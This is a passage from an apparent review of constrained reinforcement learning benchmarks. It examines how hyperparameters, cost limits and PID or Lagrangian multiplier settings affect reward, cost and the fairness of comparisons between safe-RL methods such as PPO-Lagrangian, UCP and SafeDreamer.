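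Before the sweep, all four methods used the same starting values and none had been tuned more than the others. Equal treatment can still favour one method, because the shared clipping range of 0.3 held three of them back and had no effect on FOCOPS. The main comparison used these starting values, and three of FOCOPS's six wins in it are on Point Push, one at each difficulty level. The sweeps covered only the easiest level, so it is unknown whether the two wins at the harder levels depend on the clipping range.

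This reversal concerns reward, but with the clipping range at 0.1, both methods exceed the strict cost limit of 25 and count as unsafe. PID Lagrangian has a cost of 25.1 and P3O has a cost of 25.9. Under the usual selection rule, a researcher would choose a clipping range of 0.2 for PID Lagrangian, which earns a reward of 75.3 at a cost of 24.9. The same rule would exclude nine of P3O's 11 settings, which have costs between 25.2 and 25.9. The better of the remaining two earns 38.0 at a cost that rounds to 25.0. If that setting also failed, the only one left would earn 9.8. P3O's reported reward could therefore be 82, 38 or 10, depending on how the researcher treated an excess of less than one unit.

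FOCOPS might also do better with tuning. Lowering its weight on staying near the old policy from 1.5 to 0.5 raised its reward on Point Push from 52.8 to 71.2, at a cost of 24.0. Those runs lasted 500 million steps, so the result is not directly comparable with the 81 or 82 that the PPO-based methods earned in 300 million. The sweeps show that the ranking on Point Push depends on the settings, but not which method would win if all four had thorough tuning and the same training time.

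Zhang and colleagues, who introduced FOCOPS, found that a weight of 1.5 worked best in their tests on robots with a speed limit. Other values did only 7.4% worse on average, and they concluded that FOCOPS is largely insensitive to this choice. On Point Push, however, a weight of 0.5 earned 35% more reward than 1.5, and a weight of 5 earned 32% less. A method's sensitivity to a hyperparameter can therefore differ between groups of environments.

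### How far to trust the sweeps

Noise is the main difficulty. The second sweep and the main comparison both include the starting settings, trained for the same number of steps, but their results sometimes differ widely. On Reacher Reach, P3O earned a reward of 31.4 in the sweep and 98.6 in the main comparison. Tomilin and colleagues give P3O's starting penalty weight as their largest example of a safety-specific hyperparameter affecting reward in a method other than Sauté RL. Changing it moved the reward on Reacher Reach from 31.4 to 76.5, which is less than the gap between the two results for the same setting, so chance could explain the whole effect.

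PPO-Lagrangian's cost on Point Push also differed, at 25.2 in the sweep and 17.6 in the main comparison, and PID Lagrangian's was 25.2 and 19.9. Both methods fail a strict limit in the sweep and pass comfortably in the main comparison. A few runs in which the agent learned little and rarely met a hazard could have lowered the main comparison's ten-seed averages. These gaps are larger than almost any effect of changing a setting on the same task, so costs may be less steady than the sweep's three-seed averages suggest. The clipping range's effect on reward is still credible because it is large and consistent.

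Changing one hyperparameter at a time also leaves most combinations untested. Three values for each of five hyperparameters make 243 combinations, and the first sweep tried 11. A low clipping range together with a high entropy coefficient might do better than either change alone, or might change the cost. The advantage of single changes is that they show what caused a difference. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) includes a sweep on a racing task that varied two coefficients in the multiplier's update without matched controls, so it could not show which one affected the cost.

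The sweeps left out CRPO, the fixed penalty and five of the eight environments. They also measured reward and cost on training episodes, the same kind of data the methods use to adjust their multipliers. A separate test of the finished policy could give a different cost.

### Other methods and smaller studies

*HASARD* (2025), an earlier benchmark in which agents see a video-game world through a camera, shows a similar division between methods at fixed settings. PID Lagrangian consistently met the cost limit. PPO-Lagrangian stayed close to it, but its cost fluctuated too much to meet the limit consistently. Sauté RL and P3O exceeded the limit in several environments.

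Two other methods with multipliers showed little sensitivity in their developers' own tests. *CUP* (2022) describes a method with the same multiplier rule as PPO-Lagrangian. Its performance held up as the step size changed, and the multiplier became active only when the estimated cost exceeded the limit, as the feedback explanation predicts. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), changing a temperature hyperparameter from 1 to 2 on a running task raised the cost from 19.7 to 20.3, with a limit of 25, and lowered the reward from 3,200 to 3,099. The change in cost is smaller than the variation between runs. These tests are narrow, however, and people proposing a method have a reason to show that it needs little tuning.

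People who propose a method also have a reason to show that its rivals need a lot of tuning. *CSPO* (2026) reports that PPO-Lagrangian is much more sensitive than the method it proposes to the multiplier's starting value and learning rate, with long violations or unstable costs at some values. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, also found Lagrangian methods sensitive to the multiplier's learning rate, across six tasks with five seeds. Their goal was zero cost rather than an average of 25, and their methods learned from stored past experience, so the result may not apply to the methods in CRAX. But both papers show that a multiplier controls the cost reliably only if its own hyperparameters are suitable. In CRAX, multiplying PPO-Lagrangian's step size by three or ten made little difference to its cost on the two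 Point tasks, though the tenfold increase raised its cost from 24.0 to 28.3 on Reacher Reach.

Some methods have a hyperparameter meant to trade reward for safety. *SB-TRPO* (2025) introduces one called the "safety bias", and different values gave rewards and costs that fell roughly along a straight line. A researcher tuning such a method chooses its cost more or less directly, so the steady costs in CRAX don't show how much its cost would change with tuning.

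*Safety First*, a small student project by Bradie, Haas and colleagues at Carleton College, suggests that feedback also needs enough data. The project used OmniSafe to train eight algorithms on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, in which a car steers to goals and a humanoid runs under a speed limit. On the humanoid task, PPO-Lagrangian's cost swung around the limit of 25. On the car task, at the default setting, its cost stayed above 25 while its reward was low or negative. Lowering the multiplier's learning rate raised the reward and controlled the cost better. CRAX's Point tasks hardly ever showed this pattern of a failure at the default setting that tuning reduced.

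The amount of data between updates may explain this. The default runs collected 1,024 steps before each update, barely more than one episode of 1,000 steps, so each multiplier update depended on the cost of about one episode, which could be high or low by chance. CRAX runs 2,048 copies of an environment at once, so its estimates of the average cost should be much steadier.

Collecting more steps per update also helped most in the student project. On the car task with a looser cost limit of 100, Bradie and colleagues compared 1,024 steps per update with 20,000, keeping the total amount of training about the same. PPO-Lagrangian's reward rose from under 5 to about 10, and the Lagrangian version of TRPO went from under 5 to between 10 and 25. They report no increase in the costs of the constrained algorithms. Slower multiplier learning rates also raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward at this limit,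 and the cost stayed within 100 at every rate they tried. At this looser limit, as in CRAX, settings affected reward much more than cost.

Most of the project's initial experiments used a single seed, including early runs at the limit of 25, so the failure on the car task could be partly due to chance. The failure is still a reason not to assume that costs will be as steady in ordinary comparisons as in CRAX. The default car runs trained for about 10 million steps, one fiftieth as many as in CRAX's main comparison, so the multiplier had much less time to settle.

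## Are the penalty weight and the cost limit tuned as well?

CRAX used a cost limit of 25 in every run and always gave the fixed-penalty method a penalty weight of 1. Researchers can adjust both numbers, which affect the measured cost more directly than a learning rate does. A feedback method steers the cost towards the limit, so lowering the limit by five should lower the measured cost by about five wherever the feedback works.

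### The best weight in eight environments

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how reward and cost depend on the penalty weight when it is fixed throughout training. In the revised version of March 2026, they trained PPO with 25 weights between 0.1 and 10 in eight Safety-Gymnasium environments. In four of these, the Point robot circles, steers to goals, presses buttons or pushes a box. In the other four, a simulated body (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah or Ant) runs under a speed limit. They used ten seeds per weight and 35 million steps per run. The study took 2,480 runs, including those for the comparison of update rules described below.

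For each environment, they plotted the average reward at the end of training against the average cost, with one point per weight, and smoothed the points into a curve. The slope shows how much the reward falls as the limit tightens. On Circle, the curve is steep below a cost of about 20 and fairly flat above it, so tightening the limit from 100 to 50 loses little reward, but tightening it from 20 to 10 loses a lot. On Button, the slope is roughly constant. On Hopper, the curve is steep below 25, flatter up to about 300, and steep again beyond that.

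The best weight for a given limit is the one at which the average cost equals the limit. A smaller weight lets the average cost exceed the limit, and a larger one usually reduces reward unnecessarily.

| Environment | Best weight at limit 25 | Best weight at a second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 0.80 | 1.07 (limit 10) |
| Point Goal | 2.31 | 4.67 (limit 10) |
| Point Button | 4.33 | 7.95 (limit 10) |
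| Point Push | 0.73 | 2.24 (limit 10) |
| Hopper | 1.11 | 0.07 (limit 400) |
| Walker2d | 1.19 | 0.53 (limit 400) |
| HalfCheetah | 1.70 | 0.79 (limit 400) |
| Ant | 1.28 | 0.61 (limit 400) |

At a cost limit of 25, Button needs about six times the penalty weight that Push does, because cost falls at a different rate in each task as the weight grows. Different units of reward can't explain the gap, since Spoor and colleagues rescaled the cost part of each policy update so that reward and cost have equal influence at a weight of 1. The weight a task needs is also hard to predict. In the first version of the study, from October 2025, the best weight rose with task complexity from Circle to Button, then dropped on Push, the most complex of the four.

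Anyone using a fixed weight therefore has to tune it for each environment, and even that may not be enough. Spoor and colleagues trained new agents at the best weights from their curves. With a target cost of 25, the average was 4.75 on Circle and between 0.5 and 6.3 in the four running environments. With a target of 400, it ranged from 284 on HalfCheetah to 506 on Ant, and it exceeded 400 in three of the four running environments. They attribute the deviations to the smoothing. A fixed weight also has no feedback to correct it when the estimate is off.

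### The PID update and its three gains

An automatic update removes the need to choose the weight but adds numbers of its own. The plain update, which Spoor and colleagues call gradient ascent, has a single step size. The PID update has three gains, K_P, K_I and K_D, for its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

new λ = max(0, K_P × Δ + K_I × I + K_D × D).

Here Δ is the measured cost minus the limit. I is the running sum of Δ over all updates, and the algorithm keeps this sum from falling below zero. D is the rise in cost since an earlier measurement, or zero if the cost has fallen. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the plain update.

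Suppose the limit is 25 and the measured costs are 65, 45, 25 and 15. Then Δ is 40, 20, 0 and −10, and I is 40, 60, 60 and 50. With K_I at 0.01 and the other gains at zero, λ is 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. Setting K_P to 0.01 as well changes λ to 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The penalty is now stronger while the violation is large and eases sooner as the cost falls, which makes an overshoot less likely. The derivative term would add nothing after the first measurement because the cost never rises.

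Suitable gains depend on the scale of the reward. Stooke and colleagues point out that multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but multiplies the best λ by 10, so the gains must grow by the same factor to produce the same training. The same gains can therefore have different effects in environments with different reward scales. To correct for this, they used the rescaling that Spoor and colleagues later used. With it, training on Point Goal was nearly identical whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

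### Fixed, gradient and PID updates at two limits

Spoor and colleagues compared the three ways of setting the weight at two limits in each environment, with ten seeds. These are their results for the running environments.

| Environment (limit) | Fixed: reward | Fixed: cost | Gradient: reward | Gradient: cost | PID: reward | PID: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (25) | 1,292 | 6.3 | 1,683 | 24.5 | 1,444 | 26.6 |
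| Walker2d (25) | 2,669 | 3.0 | 3,128 | 22.6 | 3,132 | 29.8 |
| HalfCheetah (25) | 2,862 | 4.8 | 2,746 | 22.3 | 2,965 | 16.8 |
| Ant (25) | −2,602 | 0.5 | 3,387 | 27.8 | 3,332 | 18.6 |
| Hopper (400) | 1,980 | 428.9 | 1,683 | 357.8 | 1,713 | 347.5 |
| Walker2d (400) | 4,334 | 410.2 | 3,400 | 381.7 | 4,089 | 417.8 |
| HalfCheetah (400) | 4,089 | 283.8 | 2,940 | 315.4 | 3,366 | 387.0 |
| Ant (400) | 4,023 | 506.3 | 2,727 | 323.5 | 2,204 | 376.7 |

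The usual rule picks the method with the highest reward among those within the cost limit. By this rule, the gradient update wins four of these eight comparisons, PID wins three and the fixed weight wins one. The winner changes with the limit in every environment except Walker2d. On Hopper, for example, the gradient update wins at a limit of 25 and PID wins at 400.

Some of the failures are small compared with the noise. PID exceeded the limit of 25 by 1.6 on Hopper, where its cost had a standard deviation of 15.7. If that is the variation across the ten seeds, the average has a standard error of about 5, and the failure is almost no evidence that the true cost is above the limit.

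The navigation environments show the same disagreement. On Push at a limit of 25, PID met the limit and the gradient update narrowly missed it. On Goal at a limit of 10, the gradient update met the limit with a cost of 9.1, while PID exceeded it with 27.5. None of the three methods met the limit of 25 on Goal. A paper that tested only Push at 25 could report that PID is safer, and one that tested only Goal at 10 could report that the gradient update is safer.

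PID's cost of 27.5 is far above the limit, probably because its gains were too low. Spoor and colleagues used K_P = K_I = 0.0001 and K_D = 0 throughout. On Goal, λ started at 1, and the best weight for a limit of 10 was 4.67. If the cost exceeds the limit by an average of 20, the integral term adds 0.002 per update, so λ would need about 1,800 updates to reach 4.67. A run of 35 million steps, with an update every 20,000 steps, has only 1,750. In the running environments, costs can exceed the limit by hundreds early in training, so the same gain moves λ much faster. The gradient update, with a step size of 0.035, also moved λ much faster.

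A larger K_I would therefore probably have brought PID's cost on Goal much closer to 10. If so, tuning can take even a feedback method from a large violation to meeting the limit, a change that CRAX's sweeps of PPO-Lagrangian and PID Lagrangian hardly ever showed. A competing method whose gains happened to be too small would then look inherently less safe.

### Does this contradict the robustness claim of 2020?

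When Stooke and colleagues introduced the PID method in 2020, they reported that it was more robust to its hyperparameters than the plain update. Spoor and colleagues concluded in the first version of their study that PID is highly sensitive to its hyperparameters. The two groups varied different things in their experiments, so both findings can be true.

| | Stooke and colleagues | Spoor and colleagues, revised version |
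|---|---|---|
| Environments | 4 from Safety Gym | 8 from Safety-Gymnasium |
| Varied | K_I over a wide range, with K_P at 0, 0.25 and 1 | Environment and cost limit |
| Kept fixed | One cost limit per environment | The three gains |
| Runs per setting | 4 | 10 |
| Measured | Violations added up over training; final reward | Average reward and cost at the end of training |

Stooke and colleagues found that a K_P of 0.25 or 1 reduced violations in all four environments for any K_I below 0.1. The environment they describe in most detail has the four-legged Doggo robot steer to goals among many hazards. There, most of the swings in cost disappeared once K_I was above 0.0001, and reward stayed fairly high until K_I reached about 0.1. A researcher who used enough proportional control could therefore set K_I without tuning it precisely. This doesn't extend to the choice of K_P, and Stooke and colleagues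 tuned the gains by hand.

Spoor and colleagues used almost no proportional control. They set K_P equal to K_I, which makes the proportional term only as large as what a single update adds to the integral term, so their PID method was close to a slow version of the plain update. Their K_P was 2,500 times smaller than the lower of the two positive values that Stooke and colleagues tested. Stooke and colleagues divided costs by 10, so the difference may be smaller in practice, but it would still be large. The revised results show that one set of gains doesn't suit every environment and limit, which Spoor and colleagues list as a limitation of using a single set. The results don't show whether a larger K_P would make PID robust.

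*LOCU* (2026), which proposes a method for handling several constraints at once, comes closer to a direct retest. It used gains similar to those of 2020 on a task with several constraints. Only a narrow range of gains, such as a K_I of 0.001, kept the costs fairly steady near their limits. This suggests that the robustness found with one constraint can weaken when several multipliers act on the same policy. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, also attribute swings and frequent violations in both plain and PID Lagrangian methods to sensitive parameters. Both papers propose alternatives to PID, so evidence that it is fragile helps their case.

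### Training to a stricter limit

The cost limit is supposed to be part of the problem, like the reward, so researchers rarely list it among the things they tuned. But algorithms also take it as an input. *SB-TRPO* objects to positive cost limits in general because they mix up the problem specification with a hyperparameter of the algorithm, which makes training depend on the environment. It aims for zero cost instead, arguing that no number of catastrophic failures is acceptable. That target suits collisions better than wear or battery use, where some cost is tolerable.

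A researcher can train an algorithm to one cost limit and judge the result by another. Suppose a Lagrangian method brings its true cost exactly to the limit it trains on, the measured cost varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 5, and the results table compares the average of three seeds with a limit of 25. An agent trained to a limit of 25 passes half the time, one trained to 22 passes about 85% of the time, and one trained to 20 passes about 96% of the time.

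Unlike a false pass, this is a real improvement, since the agent does incur less cost. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should do it deliberately, given that individual runs often break a limit that the average satisfies. The comparison becomes unfair when only one method gets the margin. If the new method trains to 20 and the baseline to 25, and both face a limit of 25, the new method will appear more reliable even if the two algorithms are identical. The margin also sacrifices some reward, depending on the slope of the curve, but almost none where the curve is flat.

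The best margin may also differ between methods. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) tested CPO and a related method, PCPO, on simulated treatment decisions with cost limits from 2.8 to 3.3. The safety measure was how often patients' lactate, a sign of poor circulation, stayed in a safe range after 20 hours. Even over this narrow range of limits, one version of CPO was almost perfectly safe at some limits and clearly less safe at others, while another version had more moderate rates at all of them. The study recommends choosing the limit jointly with the algorithm. This is sensible for a hospital that wants the best treatment policy, but in a comparison of algorithms it makes the limit another hyperparameter, and a method tuned over six limits has an advantage over one given a single limit.

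### Choosing the limit for each environment

Many comparisons use different cost limits in different environments, often for good reason. Stooke and colleagues used 25 for the Point robot steering to goals, 50 for the Car robot pressing buttons, and 200 for Doggo pressing buttons. A robot that struggles to walk might learn nothing with a limit of 25. But researchers usually pick these limits after seeing some results, and the choice affects which method wins.

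Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reported tuning the cost limit. Their method, D-ATACOM, uses a model of the robot's movement to keep its actions within a learned safe region. They compared it with four Lagrangian baselines: RCPO, PPO-Lagrangian, LagSAC and WCSAC. On a task in which a cart must carry an upright pole to a target, they tried limits of 0.1, 5, 25 and 40 for D-ATACOM, LagSAC and WCSAC, but only 5 for RCPO and PPO-Lagrangian. They aimed for the fewest violations compatible with reasonable behaviour, and ended up with a limit of 40 for D-ATACOM and 5 for all four baselines. The cost here measures how far the pole tips, so these limits aren't comparable with Safety Gym's 25.

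A shared budget would have removed the apparent imbalance but been unfair in another way, because the same budget affected D-ATACOM and WCSAC differently. With a budget of 0.1 or 5, D-ATACOM only balanced the pole at its starting position, because it treats the budget as a strict restriction and couldn't reach the target within it. WCSAC was much less sensitive, since an unattainable budget only increases its multiplier. Günster and colleagues judged every method by its measured violations and reward, not by whether it met its own budget, so D-ATACOM's larger budget didn't make the evaluation easier to pass. They tuned with ten seeds and reported results with 25. The comparison is weaker for RCPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which had no chance to benefit from another budget.

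Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) aimed for almost no cost in *SafeDreamer*, so they lowered the usual Safety-Gymnasium cost limit from 25 to 2 and retrained the baselines at the new limit. This allows unsafe contact in 0.2% of an episode's steps instead of 2.5%. SafeDreamer learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan or practise. On five tasks in which the agents see only images, one version of SafeDreamer earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier method of the same kind, with 94.3% less cost.

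SafeDreamer used a limit above zero on these tasks because its learned model makes small errors. Even in a completely safe state, the model may predict a slightly positive cost, so no plan would meet a limit of zero. On tasks with simpler sensor readings, SafeDreamer estimated cost differently and set its own limit to zero, while the baselines stayed at 2. An algorithm aiming for zero should incur less cost than one aiming for 2, so part of SafeDreamer's cost advantage on those tasks comes from its lower target. The stricter limit would normally reduce reward, yet SafeDreamer also earned more reward than those baselines.

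SafeDreamer's costs were so low that it would also pass at a limit of 25, so lowering the limit to 2 mainly affects how the baselines look. For Safe SLAC, another baseline that learns from images, Huang and colleagues kept most of the original settings, including the multiplier's learning rate, although the original limit was 25. They adjusted some other baselines, for example by giving the OmniSafe methods larger networks and raising the cost discount for Sauté RL to 0.999, which worked better. A baseline's failure at 2 doesn't show that it would fail at 25. The results support the claim that SafeDreamer is better at reaching nearly zero cost, but not that the baselines are unsafe by the benchmark's usual standard.

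### Limits that hardly matter

A cost limit binds if an agent that ignored cost would exceed it. When it doesn't bind, as in the two CRAX environments where plain PPO passed, every method should pass whatever its settings. Including such environments raises the share of passes for all methods and makes differences between them harder to see.

The air hockey task of Günster and colleagues comes close to this. A robot arm has to hit a puck into a goal without touching the sides of the table or exceeding its joint limits. The best shots are possible within those bounds, so high reward and low cost go together by the end of training. The simpler Lagrangian methods did particularly well on this task. But D-ATACOM clearly beat them on both safety and reward when one robot had to go around another. A researcher could therefore reverse the ranking of the methods by choosing one task over the other.

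A limit can also bind without affecting the reward much. On Hopper, the gradient update earned a reward of 1,683 at cost limits of both 25 and 400, as the flat stretch of the curve would suggest. A method trained to a much stricter limit than its rivals might lose no reward there.

A looser limit sometimes goes with a worse result. On Ant, the gradient update's reward fell from 3,387 at a limit of 25 to 2,727 at 400, and PID's fell from 3,332 to 2,204. *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated robot hands play the piano, varied the limit on the motors' power use from 4.32 to 144, with three seeds. CPO played less accurately at the two stricter limits than at the two looser ones, but CUP was least accurate at the loosest limit. Both methods ended above the limit of 4.32. Loosening a limit can't lower the best possible reward, because every policy that met the old limit also meets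 the new one. The drops must therefore come from noise or from how the algorithms learn. A ranking at one limit may not hold at another.

Researchers can check for these problems. Stooke and colleagues trained plain PPO in the four environments they used to test robustness and found that it far exceeded every cost limit in their experiments, so none of their methods met a limit that unconstrained training would also have met. *SteinGate* (2026) reports a narrower check, in which the proposed method's costs on Point Goal settled below limits of 25 and 40. Because the test covered only the new method, it doesn't show whether changing the limit would change the ranking against other methods.

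Spoor and colleagues recommend testing every environment at two or more limits, including at least one where the reward-cost curve is steep and one where it is flatter. They suggest 20 and 150 for Circle, 15 and 40 for Goal, 50 and 150 for Button, and 10 and 50 for Push. For Hopper they suggest 5, 200 and 400, and for the other running environments 5 and 400. They don't suggest the conventional limit of 25 for any of the eight environments.

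## How much tuning do published comparisons give each method?

To judge a comparison, readers need to know which settings researchers adjusted for each method, such as the penalty weight, cost limit and learning rates. Papers vary widely in how much of this they report. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) searched the same values for its own method and for seven baselines. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) mostly took the baselines' settings from the papers that introduced them. The table lists these two comparisons and six others. It is a sample rather than a systematic survey, so it can't show how common each practice is.

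| Comparison | New method | Baselines | Separate choice per environment? | Basis of choice | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026 | 3 discount factors, 3 critic learning rates; 4 cost budgets on velocity tasks | Same discount factors and learning rates; cost normalisation | Only cost budget and cost normalisation | Best results; for the budget, highest reward with cost below 25 | Values tried, final settings |
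| Milosevic and colleagues, 2026, Safety-Gymnasium | One setting | Settings from earlier papers | No | – | Final settings |
| Milosevic and colleagues, 2026, walking | Extensive search over constraint thresholds | Tuned PID gains | Partly, by simulated body | Likeness to human gait, for the thresholds | That they searched; final thresholds |
| Tomilin and colleagues, 2026 | None | Same starting values for all methods | No | – | Starting values and later sweeps |
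| *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, 2026 | 18 settings | 18 settings each | Chosen for the navigation experiments | Regret, after a safety check for methods with a filter | Number of settings and rule |
| Spoor and colleagues, 2025 | None | 25 fixed weights; one set of gains for PID | Only the fixed weight | Average cost equal to the limit | Weights, gains and results |
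| Günster and colleagues, 2024, cart and pole | 4 cost limits | 4 limits for two baselines, 1 for the other two | Yes | Fewest violations with reasonable behaviour | Limits tried |
| Achiam and colleagues, 2017 | Shared with the baseline as far as possible | 2 multiplier learning rates | No | Better performance | Values tried |

A list of final settings doesn't show whether the researchers searched for them. They may have used the defaults and had no tuning to report, or they may have tuned every method equally and left that out for lack of space. When a paper doesn't report its tuning, the comparison is harder to interpret, but the omission isn't evidence of unfair treatment.

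### The same search for every method

Moghimi and Ávila Pires propose utility-constrained policies (UCP), a method that penalises only the cost above a chosen budget. Suppose the budget is 25 and two episodes cost 5 and 45. Their average is 25, so they satisfy an ordinary constraint on average cost, but UCP counts an excess of 20 in the second episode, which the first episode's low cost doesn't offset. The agent also observes how much of its budget is left. During training the budget varies at random between 0 and 30, so users can change it afterwards without retraining.

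The evaluation of UCP covered 22 Safety-Gymnasium environments. In six, a simulated body runs under a speed limit, and in the other 16, the Point or Car robot navigates among hazards. The baselines came from OmniSafe: PPO-Lagrangian, Sauté RL, a version of PPO that ends an episode when the agent exceeds the safety limit, and Lagrangian and PID versions of SAC and TD3. SAC and TD3 are off-policy algorithms, meaning they learn from stored past experience. Each method had five training runs, with 1,000 test episodes per run.

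The UCP paper tried discount factors of 0.99, 0.995 and 0.999 for both UCP and the baselines, along with three learning rates for the critic, the network that predicts future reward or cost. It then chose each method's best setting for the velocity group and for the navigation group. This is much less task-specific than choosing a setting for each of the 22 environments.

OmniSafe's default settings were generally best for the baselines, except for cost normalisation, which rescales the cost signal. Turning it on helped the off-policy methods in the Push and Button environments, so Moghimi and Ávila Pires reported those results with it on. The baselines thus received a task-specific adjustment. The baselines' scores on Push and Button agree with those Ji and colleagues published for Safety-Gymnasium, so Moghimi and Ávila Pires are unlikely to have run them badly.

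The search covered only hyperparameters that have little to do with safety. The multiplier step sizes and PID gains stayed at OmniSafe's defaults. The five Lagrangian and PID baselines produced 80 results in the navigation environments, and 49 had an average cost above 25. Some exceeded 25 by less than 1, and many had confidence intervals of ±10 or wider, but others had costs of 40 or 50. Better gains might have corrected some of these failures. The finding that defaults are best applies only to the discount factor and the critic's learning rate.

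UCP also had the advantage of multi-step returns, which no baseline used. With these, a critic learns from several observed rewards plus its own prediction of what follows, rather than from one observed reward plus a prediction. UCP used ten steps in the navigation environments, where Moghimi and Ávila Pires found this worked better, and a single step in the velocity environments. The baselines didn't use multi-step returns because OmniSafe has no option for them. Moghimi and Ávila Pires acknowledge that this may have contributed to the baselines' low scores.

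### How much of the gain comes from the new constraint?

To address this problem, they built UCP-NA, a plain version of their own method, UCP. It has no penalty that applies only to excess cost, and it doesn't observe its remaining budget. This makes it an ordinary Lagrangian method, but it keeps UCP's multi-step returns and its distributional critic, which predicts the whole range of possible outcomes instead of just the average. It resembles OmniSafe's SAC-Lagrangian with better components. The table shows reward, with cost in brackets, in five of the 16 navigation environments. The 1 or 2 after a task's name is its difficulty level.

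| Environment | SAC-Lagrangian, limit 25 | UCP-NA, limit 25 | UCP-NA, limit 15 | UCP, budget 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Goal 1 | 15.4 (31.7) | 36.7 (19.2) | 36.7 (21.1) | 33.3 (11.0) |
| Car Push 1 | 1.0 (20.0) | 13.9 (25.3) | 13.1 (13.3) | 11.3 (9.4) |
| Point Button 1 | 10.3 (23.9) | 21.4 (29.8) | 16.0 (18.1) | 13.4 (15.7) |
| Point Push 1 | 0.2 (12.2) | 20.2 (26.3) | 21.3 (18.2) | 15.6 (10.4) |
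| Point Goal 2 | 1.1 (40.8) | 14.4 (21.0) | 2.0 (14.0) | 10.2 (15.4) |

UCP-NA earns far more reward than SAC-Lagrangian in all five. On Car Goal 1 it more than doubles the reward and meets the limit, which SAC-Lagrangian fails to meet. Much of UCP's reward lead over the baselines therefore comes from standard components and their settings, not from the new constraint. Moghimi and Ávila Pires say they included UCP-NA to show this. They didn't run a version without multi-step returns, so we can't tell how much the baselines lost by lacking them and how much by having a simpler critic.

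The new constraint seems to matter more for safety. With a cost limit of 25, UCP's average cost was below the limit in all 16 navigation environments, while UCP-NA's was below it in only five. UCP also exceeded the limit in fewer individual episodes. On Car Goal 1, it did so in 9% of episodes, compared with 29% for UCP-NA.

But the difference in average cost depends heavily on the limit used to train UCP-NA. Moghimi and Ávila Pires also trained UCP-NA with a limit of 15, and those agents had an average cost below 25 in all 16 environments and earned more reward than UCP in ten of them. Going by average cost and reward alone, only UCP looks reliably safe when both methods are trained with a limit of 25, but if UCP-NA is trained at 15 instead, both look safe and UCP-NA usually earns more reward.

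UCP still has the stronger case under a stricter standard. If the whole 95% confidence interval had to lie below 25, UCP would have 15 passes and UCP-NA, at a limit of 15, would have ten. UCP also handles every budget after a single training run, whereas UCP-NA needs a new run for each. But the results do not support the claim that an ordinary Lagrangian method can't keep its average cost under 25 in these environments.

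### Choosing the budget after training

In the navigation environments, Moghimi and Ávila Pires evaluated UCP with a budget of 25. In the velocity environments, they tried budgets of 0, 5, 15 and 25, and for each environment reported the budget with the highest reward among those whose average cost was below 25 with 95% confidence. They selected the budget this way because they expect users to adjust it after training. They published the results at all four budgets, so readers can easily check how much this choice matters.

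| Environment | Chosen budget | UCP at chosen budget | UCP at budget 25 | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0 | 3,290 (0.9) | 3,089 (24.8) | 3,167 (27.9) |
| HalfCheetah | 15 | 3,045 (14.9) | 3,054 (25.3) | 3,024 (17.3) |
| Hopper | 5 | 1,593 (3.6) | 1,419 (21.7) | 1,394 (23.5) |
| Humanoid | 25 | 6,362 (4.5) | 6,362 (4.5) | 6,478 (25.7) |
| Swimmer | 25 | 169 (24.1) | 169 (24.1) | 82 (27.6) |
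| Walker2d | 0 | 3,057 (0.3) | 2,995 (25.6) | 3,015 (23.7) |

UCP stays within the limit in all six environments with its chosen budgets, but it would have exceeded the limit on HalfCheetah and Walker2d with a budget of 25 everywhere. Among methods that stay within the limit, UCP has the highest average reward in five environments with its chosen budgets. With a budget of 25, it would lead in three, and PPO-Lagrangian would lead on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Sauté RL leads on Hopper either way. Most of these differences in reward are small compared with the noise, and Moghimi and Ávila Pires claim only that UCP matches or beats the baselines here.

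These passes are real, since costs of 0.3 and 14.9 are well below 25, but they are low because the agent was trained toward a lower target. The confidence check also affected the choice of budget on HalfCheetah, where it ruled out the budget with the highest reward, 25. As with the stricter training limits described earlier, the advantage comes from giving one method a safety margin that its rivals don't get.

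PPO-Lagrangian might have benefited most from such a margin. On Humanoid it earned more reward than UCP and exceeded the cost limit by only 0.7. On Ant it exceeded the limit by 2.9, but UCP's results there suggest that a much lower cost need not reduce the reward. If PPO-Lagrangian had been trained with a limit of 20, it would probably have met the actual limit in both environments and perhaps won on Humanoid.

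Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested this question on one baseline, retraining Sauté RL with a budget of 5 in all 22 environments. Its cost fell in every environment, while its reward usually stayed the same or dropped, with clear gains only on Swimmer and Walker2d. They conclude that a smaller budget isn't enough to reproduce UCP's results, which is plainly right for reward in the navigation environments. On Walker2d, however, Sauté RL's reward rose from 2,065 to 3,023, close to UCP's 3,057.

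The retraining made a large difference to constraint satisfaction. With a budget of 25, Sauté RL had an average cost below 25 in 16 of the 22 environments (73%). With a budget of 5, its average cost was below 25 in all 22, although it met the budget of 5 in only five of them. In the six environments where only the retrained agents kept the cost below 25, their reward was between −1.7 and 0.2, so they stayed safe but achieved almost nothing.

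The early-termination baseline exceeded the cost limit in five navigation environments, with costs between 25.2 and 25.9. It ends an episode once the cost passes the limit, so on difficult tasks its average cost tends to settle just above the limit. The small change of setting its internal limit to 24 would probably have turned most or all of these failures into passes.

Researchers sometimes adjust the environments as well. Moghimi and Ávila Pires point out that several earlier papers changed the length of a simulation step in Safety-Gymnasium or switched off the random layouts. Either change can alter the reward and cost an agent can achieve, so scores from those papers aren't comparable with scores from the standard benchmark.

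### Borrowed settings and matched settings

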